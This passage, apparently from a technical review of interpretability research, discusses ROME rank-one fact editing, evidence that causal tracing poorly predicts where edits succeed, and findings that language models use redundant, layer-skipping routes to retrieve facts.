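Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory. It takes a key $k_*$ for the subject, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and sets

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

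The vectors are columns, and $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$, which is small when $k$ and $k_*$ have little in common.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer outscored the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of reworded prompts. For related subjects, the correct answer still scored higher 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues also edited attention in the late layers. This led to what they call regurgitation, where a model produces the new answer but doesn't use it consistently as a fact. That suggests late attention is a poor place to insert facts in this model, though it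 may still contain some.

Tracing and editing results match on average, but not for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different MLP layers. Causal tracing identified many layers outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet the edits usually worked anyway. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

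Success was so high in most layers that it varied little within a layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

An edit may change a model's answer without removing the old fact. If a model gives Paris a score of 6 and Rome a score of 1, an edit that adds 8 to Rome changes the answer even if every weight that produced the 6 is intact. Nanda made this criticism of ROME in a later comment on *Fact Finding*, saying that it inserts "louder facts" that drown out the old ones. ROME's success therefore shows that an MLP can hold a new fact, but it is weak evidence that the same MLP held the original. The Stanford group's swap of an entire MLP is stronger evidence because it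 removed the old table of facts.

Hase and colleagues edited only MLPs, so their results don't show how editing MLPs compares with editing attention. But the results do cast doubt on Choe and colleagues' advice to target attention more than MLPs when editing Qwen models. Choe and colleagues reported no such edits, and a strong tracing effect is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

### Several routes to the same fact

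A fact may also have more than one route through the layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for these routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model and prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" at a given layer and supplied them unchanged to all later layers. If they froze the vectors late enough, the model could still name her mother tongue, German. On average, the subject needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Then they looked for layers they could skip. They chose a set of layers to process Merkel's vectors at the subject's position, with each passing its output to the next chosen layer. The layers in between received vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose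 mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those in-between layers to process Merkel.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the route, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Routes that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different, usually deeper route | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of the deeper route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

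For about a third of the facts, the early part of one route also worked with the later part of another. This may explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in processing the subject, whether or not the model stores the fact there. Because of the deeper routes, a fact can also survive damage to a layer that the model normally uses to recall it.

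Later positions seem to read the subject at more than one depth. In Llama, the finished vector without the earlier ones was enough to produce the answer for only 56% of the facts. About half of the shorter routes needed at least one of their layers to pass subject information to later words. Attention therefore does some of its reading while the model is still computing the answer. Removing the heads that read the subject at one depth may leave others that read it at another.

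It is unclear whether models normally use the deeper routes, because Hochman and colleagues forced the subject through them. Their search always skipped as many layers as it could, so it may have missed other routes. They also treated each layer as a unit, so a route through five layers could depend on the attention in some of them and the MLPs in others.
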